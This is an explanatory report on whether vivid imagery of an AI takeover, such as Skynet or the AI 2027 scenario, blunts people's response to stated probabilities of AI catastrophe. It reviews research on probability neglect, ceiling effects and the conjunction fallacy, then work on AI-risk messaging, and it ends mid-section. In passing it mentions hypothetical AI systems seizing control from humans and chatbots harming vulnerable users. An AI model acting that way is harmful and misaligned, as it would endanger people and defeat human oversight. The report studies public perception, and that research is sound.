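# Vivid AI takeover imagery and people's response to stated catastrophe probabilities

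## The question and what would count as an answer

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize control of the world from humans, perhaps killing everyone. Some AI researchers take the possibility seriously enough to estimate its probability. People in the field use the nickname p(doom) for a personal estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Much of the public knows the same idea as a story about robots or a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). Someone who wants to warn or reassure people about AI can therefore use a probability, a vivid image or both.

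Suppose one person reads that AI has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity, and another reads that the chance is 10%. The second figure is a hundred times the first, so one might expect the second reader to worry more and want stricter laws. If both messages came with a picture of a killer robot, the picture might frighten both readers so much that the number stopped mattering to them. Or it might make the number matter more, by giving meaning to a percentage they would otherwise skim past.

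The answer matters for policy. If people's worry depends on the stated probability, experts who revise their estimates will also shift public demand for regulation. If it depends on vivid imagery of a takeover, people will ask for much the same laws at 0.1% as at 10%.

### Chances, worry and feeling

The stated probability is the chance of an outcome given in a message or survey question, while the believed probability is the chance the respondent personally assigns to it. The two can differ widely. Someone who reads that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction may distrust the source and go on believing 5%, and someone who reads 10% may think the subject is science fiction. Such people can look indifferent to probability when they are only relying on their own estimates. This is one reason a response that doesn't change with the stated odds need not be a mistake.

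Concern is how worried a person reports being about the outcome, usually on a numbered scale. Policy support is how strongly the person favours a measure meant to prevent it, such as compulsory safety tests for large AI models. Worry and decisions can respond differently to the same odds, so a survey that measures only worry can miss a response. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) describes a study in which people named the highest price they would pay for various risky investments. Their prices moved with the stated chances of gain and loss, but the worry they reported hardly changed.

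A vivid framing describes an outcome through concrete images, agents, victims or events, such as a paragraph in which machines cut the power to a city's hospitals and then hunt the survivors. An abstract framing uses general or statistical terms, such as "risk of extinction from AI". This report focuses mainly on takeover imagery, which is vivid framing that uses pictures or stories of robots or a superintelligent AI seizing control from humans.

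Probability neglect occurs when people's judgments barely change despite a large change in the chance of an outcome, because the outcome itself arouses strong feeling. Sunstein named the phenomenon and argues that it adds to public demand for regulation of unlikely dangers. But people also respond weakly to small probabilities when nothing frightening is in view. Sunstein cites work by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues on insurance, in which the average premium people would pay did not differ between risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of those risks, and few people have any sense of whether 1 in 100,000 is a lot. Readers given a single figure about AI may have the same trouble. So if people who see a killer robot worry equally at 0.1% and at 10%, we can't attribute that to the robot without knowing how people respond to those two figures when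 they see no robot.

A picture can also raise the believed probability, because events that come easily to mind seem likelier (the availability heuristic). Sunstein distinguishes this misjudgment of the chance from probability neglect, in which people stop using the chance, but concedes that in practice it is often hard to know which process is at work. It would help to ask respondents, after they see the picture, how likely they think the catastrophe is. If someone reads a probability of 1%, comes to believe 10% after seeing the robot, and then worries as much as anyone else who believes 10%, the picture has changed their estimate and they have not neglected probability.

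### The electric shock experiment

The best-known demonstration that feeling can weaken the pull of probability comes from two researchers at the University of Chicago. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine taking part in an experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome, and to name the most they would pay to avoid it. For some participants the bad outcome was a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". For others it was a $20 penalty. Rottenstreich and Hsee also varied the chance of the bad outcome, which was 1% for some participants, 99% for others and 100% for the rest. Sunstein reports the median price (the middle one when all the answers stand in order) for the 1% and 99% groups:

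| Bad outcome | Median price to avoid a 1% chance | Median price to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The people facing the penalty offered amounts roughly in line with their expected loss. A 1% chance of losing $20 costs 20 cents on average and a 99% chance costs $19.80, so they overpaid at the low end and came close at the high end. The people facing the shock offered almost as much to avoid a 1% chance of it as a 99% chance. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) calculate in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that when the risk rose 99-fold, the price of avoiding the shock rose by a factor of 1.43, against 18 for the penalty.

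People paid less to avoid a 99% chance of the shock than to avoid a 99% chance of losing $20, which suggests that they didn't find the shock worse. If $10 is a fair measure of how much the typical participant disliked a nearly certain shock, scaling that price in proportion to the risk would give about 10 cents at 1%, but the median offer was $7.

Rottenstreich and Hsee built their explanation on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. According to prospect theory, people give small chances too much weight and large chances too little, so a graph of decision weight against actual chance is roughly S-shaped. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that the graph bends more sharply when an outcome arouses feeling. People then react strongly to the step from impossible to barely possible, and to the step from nearly certain to certain, but only weakly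 to differences in between. If takeover imagery works this way, we would expect worry to jump between "no chance" and 0.1%, then rise very little from 0.1% to 10% and beyond.

A similar pattern appeared with pleasant outcomes. Forty people chose between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss; when there was a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) tested the kiss question on 7,218 people and found a very small difference in the opposite direction (47% chose the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain). It did not repeat the shock experiment. *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* (Suter, Pachur and Hertwig, 2015) found that the same students were less sensitive to probability when choosing between drugs with unpleasant side effects than when choosing between losses of money. But a rule that ignores probability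 altogether best described only 31% of the students in one version of the drug task and 22.5% in another.

### Level effects and flattening

An experiment on AI that followed this model would need at least four groups of people. Two groups would read an abstract warning, with a stated probability of 1% for one group and 10% for the other. The other two would read a vivid description of a takeover with the same probabilities. Everyone would then rate their concern from 0 to 100. The table gives three sets of invented results that such an experiment might produce.

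| Invented result | Abstract, 1% | Abstract, 10% | Vivid, 1% | Vivid, 10% | Rise in average concern from vividness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 30 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 22.5 |
| Restored sensitivity | 10 | 12 | 40 | 60 | 39 |
| Level effect only | 30 | 50 | 45 | 65 | 15 |

In the flattening row, readers of the abstract warning worry 20 points more at 10% than at 1%, while readers of the vivid version worry only 5 points more. The vivid description has weakened the link between stated probability and concern, as we would expect from probability neglect.

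In the row for restored sensitivity, readers of the abstract warning worry little at either probability, and only 2 points more at 10% than at 1%. Readers of the vivid version worry more overall, and 20 points more at 10% than at 1%. A campaigner could use such a result to defend vivid images, because people who saw them took more account of the odds than people who did not.

The last row shows a level effect, meaning that the framing changes average concern by the same amount whatever the stated probability. Vividness adds 15 points at both 1% and 10%, so the gap in concern between the two probabilities stays at 20 points.

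Average concern goes up in every row. It goes up most in the row where vividness makes people more responsive to the odds. A researcher who showed people a robot, found that they worried more and announced a case of probability neglect would be guessing, since the same finding fits all three rows. The informative quantity is a difference between differences:

(vivid at 10% − vivid at 1%) − (abstract at 10% − abstract at 1%)

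Statisticians call this an interaction. It is −15 for flattening, +18 for restored sensitivity and 0 for the pure level effect. It can't be calculated from a study that gives every respondent the same probability or no probability.

An interaction is also harder to estimate precisely than a rise in the average. The rise is the difference between two halves of the sample, the people who read the vivid version and those who read the abstract one. The interaction is the difference between two gaps, each of which carries the random error of two smaller groups. With 100 people in each of the four groups, and answers that typically lie about 25 points from the average, the standard error (the usual measure of how far chance could have moved an estimate) is about 2.5 points for the rise and 5 points for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the rise would take four times as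 many people. A study can therefore be large enough to establish that takeover imagery frightens people but too small to establish whether it makes them less responsive to the stated probability.

The vivid and abstract versions must also describe the same event, as nearly as possible. If the abstract message mentions "serious harm from AI" and the vivid one shows the last humans dying, people who see the vivid one learn of a worse outcome, so it is sensible for them to worry more.

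### Points or percentages

Sunstein ran a four-group experiment of this kind on arsenic in drinking water, with 83 University of Chicago law students. Each student gave the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk, which was 1 in a million for some and 1 in 100,000 for others. Some students also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful".

Among students who read the plain description, the average price rose from $71.25 at the lower risk to $194.44 at the higher one, an increase of 173%. Among those who read the gruesome description, it rose from $132.95 to $241.30, an increase of 81%. Sunstein thought this highly suggestive of probability neglect, but granted that the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. In dollars, the increases are about $123 and $108, which is close to what we would see if the gruesome description raised prices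 by the same amount at both risks. The averages can therefore support either reading, depending on whether one compares percentages or dollars. Sunstein and Zeckhauser report a later run at Harvard Law School in which the average rose from about $59 to $241 with the plain description and from $211 to $250 with the gruesome one. There the gruesome description produced the smaller increase in both percentages and dollars, though one of the Harvard groups had only 13 students.

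Percentages are defensible for prices, because standard economic theory expects people to pay for removing a small risk nearly in proportion to its size. Ratings of concern have no such benchmark. Nobody can check whether a person who answers 60 is twice as worried as one who answers 30, so it is safer to compare ratings in points. In the invented level effect above, concern rises by 67% among abstract readers (30 to 50) and by 44% among vivid readers (45 to 65). Percentages would show flattening here even though the vivid description only added 15 points to everybody's answer, so analysts should choose the measure before they see the data.

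### Ceiling effects

When people's answers are already at or near the top of a rating scale, the scale can't show any further rise in worry. This is called a ceiling effect, and it can look exactly like flattening.

Suppose, in another invented case, that moving from 1% to 10% would add 20 points to everyone's worry, whatever they had read. Of the people who saw the vivid description with the 1% figure, half answer 65 and half answer 95, for an average of 80. At 10%, the less worried half answer 85. The more worried half would answer 115, but the scale stops at 100, so they answer 100. The average is therefore 92.5, a rise of 12.5 points instead of 20. If the people who read the abstract description were far enough below 100 to show the full 20-point rise, the analyst would calculate an interaction of −7.5 and wrongly conclude that the vivid description had dulled people's response to the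 odds, when the limit of the scale had caused the difference.

Ceiling effects are more likely with human extinction than with most subjects, because many people will give the highest available answer to any question about how bad it would be. Policy questions have ceilings too. If 85% of respondents already favour safety tests for AI when the stated probability is 1%, support can rise by at most 15 percentage points when it is 10%. Scores can also be too low, and the abstract readers in the restored-sensitivity row (10 and 12) may be so close to the bottom of the scale that real differences between them don't show up.

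The electric shock experiment avoids this objection because participants answered in dollars. The median price for avoiding a 99% chance of a shock was $10, while people facing the cash penalty went as high as $18, so the shock group could have offered more. Researchers who study AI can leave similar room for higher answers by asking how much extra tax people would pay, or how long a delay in useful AI products they would accept, in return for a lower risk. If they use a rating scale, they need to report how many people chose the top answer as well as the average, because an average of 60 could come from 60% of respondents answering 100 and the rest answering 0.

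## The case that takeover imagery crowds out probability

The argument that pictures of an AI takeover blunt people's response to the odds has four steps:

1. When an outcome arouses strong feeling, people attend to the outcome and hardly notice its chance.
2. Pictures and stories of an AI takeover arouse that kind of feeling.
3. People with such pictures in mind therefore react in much the same way whether the stated probability is 0.1% or 10%.
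4. Politicians respond to those people, so the law ends up guarding against the worst case, however unlikely it is.

The claims about feeling and about law come mainly from Sunstein, who in 2002 had terrorism and nuclear waste in mind. The other claims come from writers on AI.

### Fear and estimates

Most theories of choice assume that people make risky decisions by judging how bad each outcome would be and how likely it is, then combining the two. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued that emotion also affects decisions independently of this calculation. The fear people feel while deciding often differs from their own estimate of the danger, and when it does, the fear often determines what they choose. For example, someone who accepts that flying is safer than driving may still drive because they are afraid to fly.

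Sunstein summarises experiments in which people waited through a countdown for an electric shock, knowing its strength and probability. Their physical arousal depended on the shock's strength but not its probability. Arousal is different from a decision, though, and in the investment study mentioned earlier, the odds affected the prices people named but not how much they worried.

Peter Sandman and colleagues, whose work Sunstein also describes, asked people how threatened they felt and what they intended to do about it. They compared radiation from nuclear waste, which makes people angry, with radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground), which doesn't. People responded to the nuclear waste the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. When the waste and the radon carried equal risks, people felt much more threatened by the waste, and the gap was about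 as large as a 4,000-fold difference in risk would produce. Explaining how the risks compared with ordinary ones reduced the gap only to the equivalent of a 2,000-fold difference.

These are large effects, but nuclear waste and radon differ in blame as well as imagery, since somebody is responsible for the waste. A story in which a careless company loses control of its AI might provoke the same anger even if it had no robots in it.

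The medians in Sunstein's arsenic experiment make probability neglect look clearer than the full results do. Among students who read a plain description of the cancer, the median amount they would pay to remove the risk was $25 at 1 in a million and $100 at 1 in 100,000. Among those who read a gruesome description, it was $100 at both. But students chose from seven amounts ($0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, or $800 and over), so the median could stay at $100 while many of them chose a higher amount. Sunstein advises caution with the medians, and the average amount in the gruesome groups did rise.

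The experiment gives stronger evidence that probability affected the students' prices than that the gruesome wording did. Across both descriptions, the average price rose from about $104 to $221 when the risk was ten times higher, a statistically significant change. It rose from about $130 to $188 with the gruesome wording, but with 83 students that difference could easily have been chance.

Risks of 1 in 100,000 are also a poor stand-in for the figures people quote about AI, such as 1% and 10%, which most people know from weather forecasts. Rottenstreich and Hsee's shock experiment is the better guide because it used chances of 1% and 99%, and it supports a strong form of the claim.

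People may still consider the odds when they would lose something by ignoring them. Sunstein cites a study by Matthew Harrington which found that frequent travellers would give up less money and waiting time than other people to reduce a small risk of an air disaster. Respondents give up nothing when they answer most survey questions about AI regulation. A programmer who would lose a tool she uses every day might care a lot whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% or 10%.

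Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, object more broadly to Sunstein's picture of an irrational public, arguing that cultural values shape which dangers people fear. The objection carries some weight because Sunstein relies on Slovic's research on emotion and risk. If they are right, the same robot image could alarm a viewer who distrusts large companies and bore one who admires them, and averaging their responses would hide both reactions.

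### Skynet and the pool of worry

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, make the fullest case that takeover imagery distorts judgment. Their main example of a "charismatic" threat is Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and sets out to exterminate humanity. The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for the quality that leads people to treat a leader as having superhuman powers. Conservationists use it for animals that attract public affection, such as the Siberian tiger, which people care about far more than the sandy blind mole-rat, another endangered species.

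Agar and Vilaça distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic causes of changes in how much people worry about a threat. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, and an extrinsic cause is anything else, such as a film with good actors. In the television series *The Last of Us*, a mutated *Cordyceps* fungus infects people and brings humanity close to extinction. A scientific paper reporting such infections in mice would be a sound reason to worry more about fungi, but a gripping drama is not. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT gave people some evidence for worrying more about superintelligence, but they conjecture that Skynet accounts for part of the increase in worry.

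Agar and Vilaça fear that Skynet uses up worry that climate change deserves, and that it crowds out discussion of lost jobs and of the electricity that AI models consume. The psychologist Elke Weber, who co-wrote *Risk as Feelings*, proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry" because their attention is limited, so more worry about one danger leaves less for the rest. Weber (2006) had also argued that feelings and associations influence people's sense of risk at least as much as analysis does, which helps explain why a gradual danger like global warming alarms so few people.

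Whether people worry too much about superintelligence depends on how likely it is to harm them, which Agar and Vilaça do not try to estimate. They can therefore argue that films change people's worry for a bad reason, but not that people end up too worried. A film can even push worry in the right direction. They grant that *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) did this by making climate change more gripping for the public, though climate scientists do not take its sudden ice age seriously.

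Their argument also concerns how much people worry, not how their worry changes with the odds, so it would hold even if Skynet raised worry by the same amount at every probability. To infer probability neglect from charisma, we have to assume that a film robot affects people the way the prospect of an electric shock does.

People may not have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. Agar and Vilaça allow that collective worry might grow. Someone frightened by a takeover story may well become more alert to police use of faulty face recognition, too. Researchers have begun using news headlines about AI to test whether worry about one risk displaces worry about another.

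Other scholars also complain that dramatic AI stories win attention for reasons unrelated to the size of the risk. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in 2020 about common stories of AI. In one type, which the researchers call "existentially spectacular", AI surpasses humans and takes over. The academics thought that sensational stories attracted attention and advertising money, while stories about ordinary uses of AI went untold. These are specialists' opinions about what the public takes from stories, and the researchers did not ask the public.

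### Fright or entertainment

Agar and Vilaça remark that few people who hear a warning about Skynet need to ask what it is. This is evidence that people know about Skynet, but they can know about it without fearing it. Millions have paid to see the *Terminator* films and enjoyed them, and many would find it hard to take a politician's warning about killer robots seriously.

President Bill Clinton seems to have foreseen this problem when warning about the Y2K bug, a fault in how old software stored dates. In the late 1990s, he told Americans that the bug could cause serious trouble and that it was "not one of the summer movies". He presumably expected the resemblance to a film to weaken his warning.

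No published experiment seems to have shown people robots from films and measured whether they then fear real AI more or take it less seriously. The answer affects how we should interpret concern that stays the same when the stated probability changes. If the robots make the subject seem silly, people may report little concern at both 0.1% and 10%. They would be ignoring the odds, as in probability neglect, but out of disbelief instead of fear. Getting them to heed the odds would then require persuading them that the danger was real, and calming them down would not help.

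Opinions also differ on whether decades of robot films have made people more or less fearful. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, covers two speakers who think a century of robot fiction has taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step. One could as easily argue that this fiction has made the idea familiar and therefore less frightening.

The closest evidence is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% over the event, and people who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less (correlation −0.38). They may have grown jaded, but they may just as easily have already taken the arguments into account. Knowing the arguments about AI risk is also different from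 knowing the *Terminator* films, so the survey can't show how the films affect people's response to stated probabilities.

### Why a detailed story feels likelier

A film plot is far more detailed than a phrase like "risk of extinction from AI". Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as told, because one more thing has to happen. Yet people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction effect or conjunction fallacy.

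In work published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people within the next year. They asked others about an earthquake in California that would cause a flood with the same death toll. The second group gave the higher probability, although any flood that fits their description also fits the first.

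To see how large the mistake could be with AI, suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most people is 4%. Suppose also that one such catastrophe in four would begin with a military AI, that one in five of those would involve nuclear missiles, and that in one in ten of those robots would then hunt the survivors. The chance of the whole plot is

4% × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 0.02%

The film's plot is 200 times less likely than AI catastrophe in general. Viewers who leave the cinema thinking that events will probably follow the plot are mistaken, even if they are right to worry about AI.

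The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related argument in a 2018 newspaper essay. He wrote that people are bad at judging small probabilities and instead imagine scenarios, so they may worry as much about a science-fiction plot as about a real hazard. He counted annihilation by AI among the modern equivalents of the Y2K bug. Freitas-Groff (2018) replied in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* and interpreted Pinker's concern as being about the conjunction fallacy.

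That label fits only part of what Pinker says. He adds that the more ways people can imagine bad things happening, the more likely they think it is that something bad will happen. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because although extra detail makes a single story less probable, a separate route to disaster adds to the total chance. Someone who had never considered that an AI might copy itself onto other computers can reasonably raise their estimate a little after learning that it might.

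Serious forecasts can mislead in the same way as films. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes the arrival of superintelligence in great detail. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticises it for resting on a familiar chain of claims about superintelligence. If each of five links had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance. A reader absorbed in the story may put the chance of the whole chain much closer to 80%.

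In these cases, the detail changes how likely people think the event is, so they aren't neglecting probability. Sunstein reports that people would pay more for flight insurance against losses from terrorism than against losses from all causes, including terrorism. He thinks the word "terrorism" brings up images that crowd out any judgment of probability. But the word might equally have made a crash seem likelier, and we can't tell which happened from the amounts people would pay alone.

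A takeover film would raise the same ambiguity. If the film only made catastrophe seem more likely, warning viewers about the conjunction effect might help, but repeating the official figure might not.

### From public fear to law

Sunstein argues that interest groups exploit the demand for regulation that probability neglect creates. Sunstein and Zeckhauser add that frightened people tend to exaggerate the benefits of preventive measures, which leads to harmful overreaction in both politics and private life.

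Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, think worst-case scenarios have already shaped policy. They cite a 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated a warning from the Center for AI Safety about the "risk of extinction from AI". They also cite SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for the most advanced AI models. They want policymakers to think less about the greatest possible harm and more about how companies and institutions build and use AI now.

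Neither example shows the influence of vivid imagery. The warning that von der Leyen repeated was a single abstract sentence that didn't mention robots. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047.

Pinker cites older examples in which fear of a worst case drove policy, including the nuclear arms race of the 1960s and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The arms race followed false reports that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. But in both cases officials had told the public that the danger was probable. People who believed them were misinformed about the odds, so we don't need probability neglect to explain their support.

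Worst-case laws could also come about without a frightened public. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng says that large AI companies have urged governments to regulate their competitors, and that alarming statements win attention and investment. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) make a related complaint about extreme rhetoric in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. If lobbying produces the laws, they could look the same whether or not voters respond to probability.

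American law places some limits on regulators who act on fear alone. Sunstein points to a 1980 case in which the leading opinion of the Supreme Court required the workplace safety agency to show a "significant" risk before regulating, and to a 1991 decision in which a federal court struck down a regulation because its costs were disproportionate to its benefits. These rulings bind agencies, but a legislature has more freedom to pass a strict AI law. So the claim that policy follows the worst case is more plausible for elected politicians than for regulators.

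Sunstein has not simply extended his diagnosis to AI. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls it a terrible idea in general for regulators to concentrate on eliminating the worst case, but he finds the approach attractive under certain conditions, including that the worst case is very bad and not improbable. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, he names AI as a possible example of a danger to which nobody can assign a probability, and he accepts that strong precautions can be reasonable when a catastrophe is possible and its probability is unknown.

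## The case that abstract warnings are ignored and vivid ones correct this

Sunstein fears that people overreact to unlikely dangers, but other writers think people barely react to the worst dangers. On this view, most people ignore a phrase like "risk of extinction from AI", whatever probability comes with it, and need a concrete picture before they take the danger seriously.

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Wiener (2016) argues that people neglect rare catastrophes partly because nothing brings such events to mind, which he calls the unavailability heuristic. He also attributes the neglect to mass numbing, the tendency for people's feelings not to grow with the number of deaths. The public often worries more than experts about dangers it has experienced, but Wiener expects it to worry less than experts about catastrophes that almost never happen.

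An AI takeover only partly fits this description. Nobody has experienced one, but almost everyone has seen one in a film, which may make the danger unusually easy to bring to mind unless viewers treat such films as mere entertainment.

### Dangers nobody has lived through

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) says people can come to feel at risk by suffering the consequences themselves, usually more than once, or by reading an expert's statistical summary. She thinks the summary worries people much less.

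Weber also worked on an experiment that shows how experience can lead people to discount a rare event. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered 100 students in Haifa choices with real payoffs. In one, a student could accept a certain loss of 3 points or run a 10% risk of losing 32. Half of the students read the odds. The others had to learn them by clicking two buttons, each of which produced random outcomes from one of the options, as many times as they liked before choosing. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of those who read the odds and 28% of those who sampled.

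Most students sampled too few times to learn much. When a button had a 10% chance of winning 32 points, the typical student tried it seven times, and 18 of the 25 students never saw the win. Weber concludes that people who judge by experience tend to give a rare event too little weight until it happens and too much afterwards.

Everyday life with AI resembles a small sample of this kind. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year, there would be a 74% chance of 30 years passing without one, and a person who lived through them might reasonably feel that the warnings had been wrong. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it. Wiener thinks this inability to learn from experience is the best argument for taking precautions.

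But the same experiment also complicates the claim that people ignore stated odds. The students who read the odds behaved as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was, as prospect theory predicts. Someone who reads that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction has also been told the odds of a rare outcome, so we might expect that person to worry too much. If such readers don't worry, one possible explanation is that they don't believe the figure, whereas a student in a laboratory has no reason to doubt the odds of a gamble.

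Weber's explanation is that the figure arouses no feeling. She cites research by Marwan Sinaceur and Chip Heath in which reports about "mad cow disease" frightened people more than reports that used a scientific name for the same illness. She suggests simulating the concrete consequences of global warming for places where people live or like to visit. She also cautions that extra worry about global warming may leave people less worried about other risks that matter.

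### Psychological distance

Many researchers explain the weakness of abstract warnings by psychological distance, which is how remote an event feels from oneself, here and now. An event can feel distant because it is far away in time or space, would happen to people unlike oneself, or is unlikely to happen at all. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people think about distant things more abstractly. Weber had already applied the idea to climate, contrasting a hurricane due tomorrow with coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years. People picture the hurricane in detail, and those details evoke emotion.

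An AI takeover would be distant in likelihood and perhaps in time, although it would affect the reader's family as much as anyone's. The theory therefore seems to predict that a lower stated probability makes a takeover feel vaguer as well as less likely. If so, vivid descriptions would help most at low probabilities, when people picture a takeover least clearly.

Large replications have cast doubt on the idea that psychological distance makes people think more abstractly. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions for *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. Distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, against 0.92 in the original study, and distance in space had an effect of 0.04, against 0.55. Likelihood, the kind of distance that matters most for stated probabilities, had an effect of 0.03, which could easily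 have been zero.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, attributes these results to inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing materials, and reports a new study in which distance in time did have an effect. But the *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly chosen studies with larger samples and failed to reproduce 19 of them.

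People may feel little when they read an abstract warning, but the claim that an event's low probability makes them picture it abstractly lacks good support. Making a danger feel nearer also may not change behaviour, since researchers who have tried this with climate change report inconsistent results.

### Why a warning about extinction might fail

Campaigners have applied these ideas most directly to AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied how to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which ran the polling they use. They take the danger of extinction seriously, so their advice that campaigners talk about something else is a judgment about persuasion, not the size of the risk.

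They offer three psychological reasons why the extinction message fails:

- **Avoidance of death.** People who are reminded that they will die tend to defend themselves by dismissing the message and holding on to their existing beliefs. A slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may attract attention and then provoke this defence.
- **Exponential growth bias.** People underestimate repeated doubling. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, but someone who expects it to grow by the same amount each year will guess 11. Such a person may find a forecast like *AI 2027* unrealistic because the change it describes is so fast.
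- **Lack of personal reference.** People remember information better when they can connect it to themselves, and nobody has any experience of a superintelligent AI taking over.

These mechanisms would affect people's response to the odds differently. Exponential growth bias lowers the probability people believe, so a trusted expert might correct it just by stating a figure. Avoidance of death gives people a reason to turn away at any probability, and a film full of corpses could make them more likely to do so. Only the lack of personal reference is a clear reason to describe the risk more concretely. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they infer all three from research on other subjects and have no direct experiments on AI.

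Some evidence suggests that people can engage with the idea of extinction. After the Harvard event covered in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But the respondents had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, unlike most of the public, who rank AI low among their priorities.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the best and worst in each set at prompting action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

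This method ranks the messages against each other but doesn't measure how much any of them moved people. Someone alarmed by all 18 would still have had to put some last. The test also compared messages by theme and style, not by stated probability, so we can't tell whether the extinction messages would have done better with a higher one.

The test did not favor vivid messages either. One of the mental health messages was a very short story about a good AI therapist that eventually made its user doubt what was real. It did badly enough to lower the average for its theme. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that tangible risks work better than "emotionally vivid but detached storytelling". They also suspect that killer robots and other film clichés make a takeover seem too silly for serious politics. Takeover imagery is therefore a poor example of the concreteness they recommend.

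Instead, they want campaigners to talk about harms people already fear, such as losing a job or seeing a child become dependent on a chatbot. They cite the public reaction to reports of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with AI. Stories like these, they write, can draw attention to AI "regardless of how common they may be". They are openly recommending that campaigners use the availability heuristic, which would work just as well for an extremely rare harm.

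They hope public anger about present harms will lead to independent audits, safety tests and liability rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, though they admit it might produce only age limits for chatbots. Even if the plan succeeded, people would support these laws for reasons unrelated to extinction, so public support would probably not change if experts cut their estimates of extinction risk from 10% to 0.1%.

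### One victim or many

An experiment with stories about AI gives somewhat better support for vividness. Tabi Ward led it for an honours thesis, and the 2024 post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes the results. Ward and colleagues wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. They recruited 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, gave each person one story, and measured their concern about AI risks before and after.

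Every story raised concern, and the single-victim versions raised it more. Concern was 0.06 lower among people who read the statistical versions (coefficient −0.06, p = 0.016). That difference is tiny on any ordinary rating scale, although chance alone would rarely produce one that large in a sample of this size.

Ward and colleagues also asked how vivid the stories were, and calculated that vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06. The post calls this full mediation because the remaining 0.02 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But they didn't control how vivid each reader found a story, so people who were already more concerned may have given higher vividness ratings.

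The post is inconsistent about how vivid readers found the single-victim stories. The text says they found them more vivid than the statistical ones, while a figure caption says less vivid. The results support the text because, if vividness raises concern, the negative result for vividness can arise only if the statistical stories were less vivid.

The most compelling story, about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was the only hypothetical one, as the others came from news reports. So a story can be effective even if it didn't happen. But none of the stories involved a takeover or varied the chance of harm.

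It is also doubtful that the extra concern is a correction. A deepfake that ruins one person's life does less harm than a wave of deepfakes that affects thousands, yet people who read about the single victim worried more about AI. That worry may make them more likely to act, but it doesn't suggest that vividness helps people judge how large a risk is.

### Stories about the reader's own life

In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Michigan tried to make distant events feel personal by having people write themselves into stories about those events. Their system asks people about their lives, uses a language model to write the opening of a story about them, and then suggests phrases as they continue it. They ran one experiment with 1,007 Americans and another with 894.

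In the first experiment, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut money for training scientists. In the second, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. In each experiment, one comparison group read someone else's story on the same subject, and another used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the system's effects in standard deviations.

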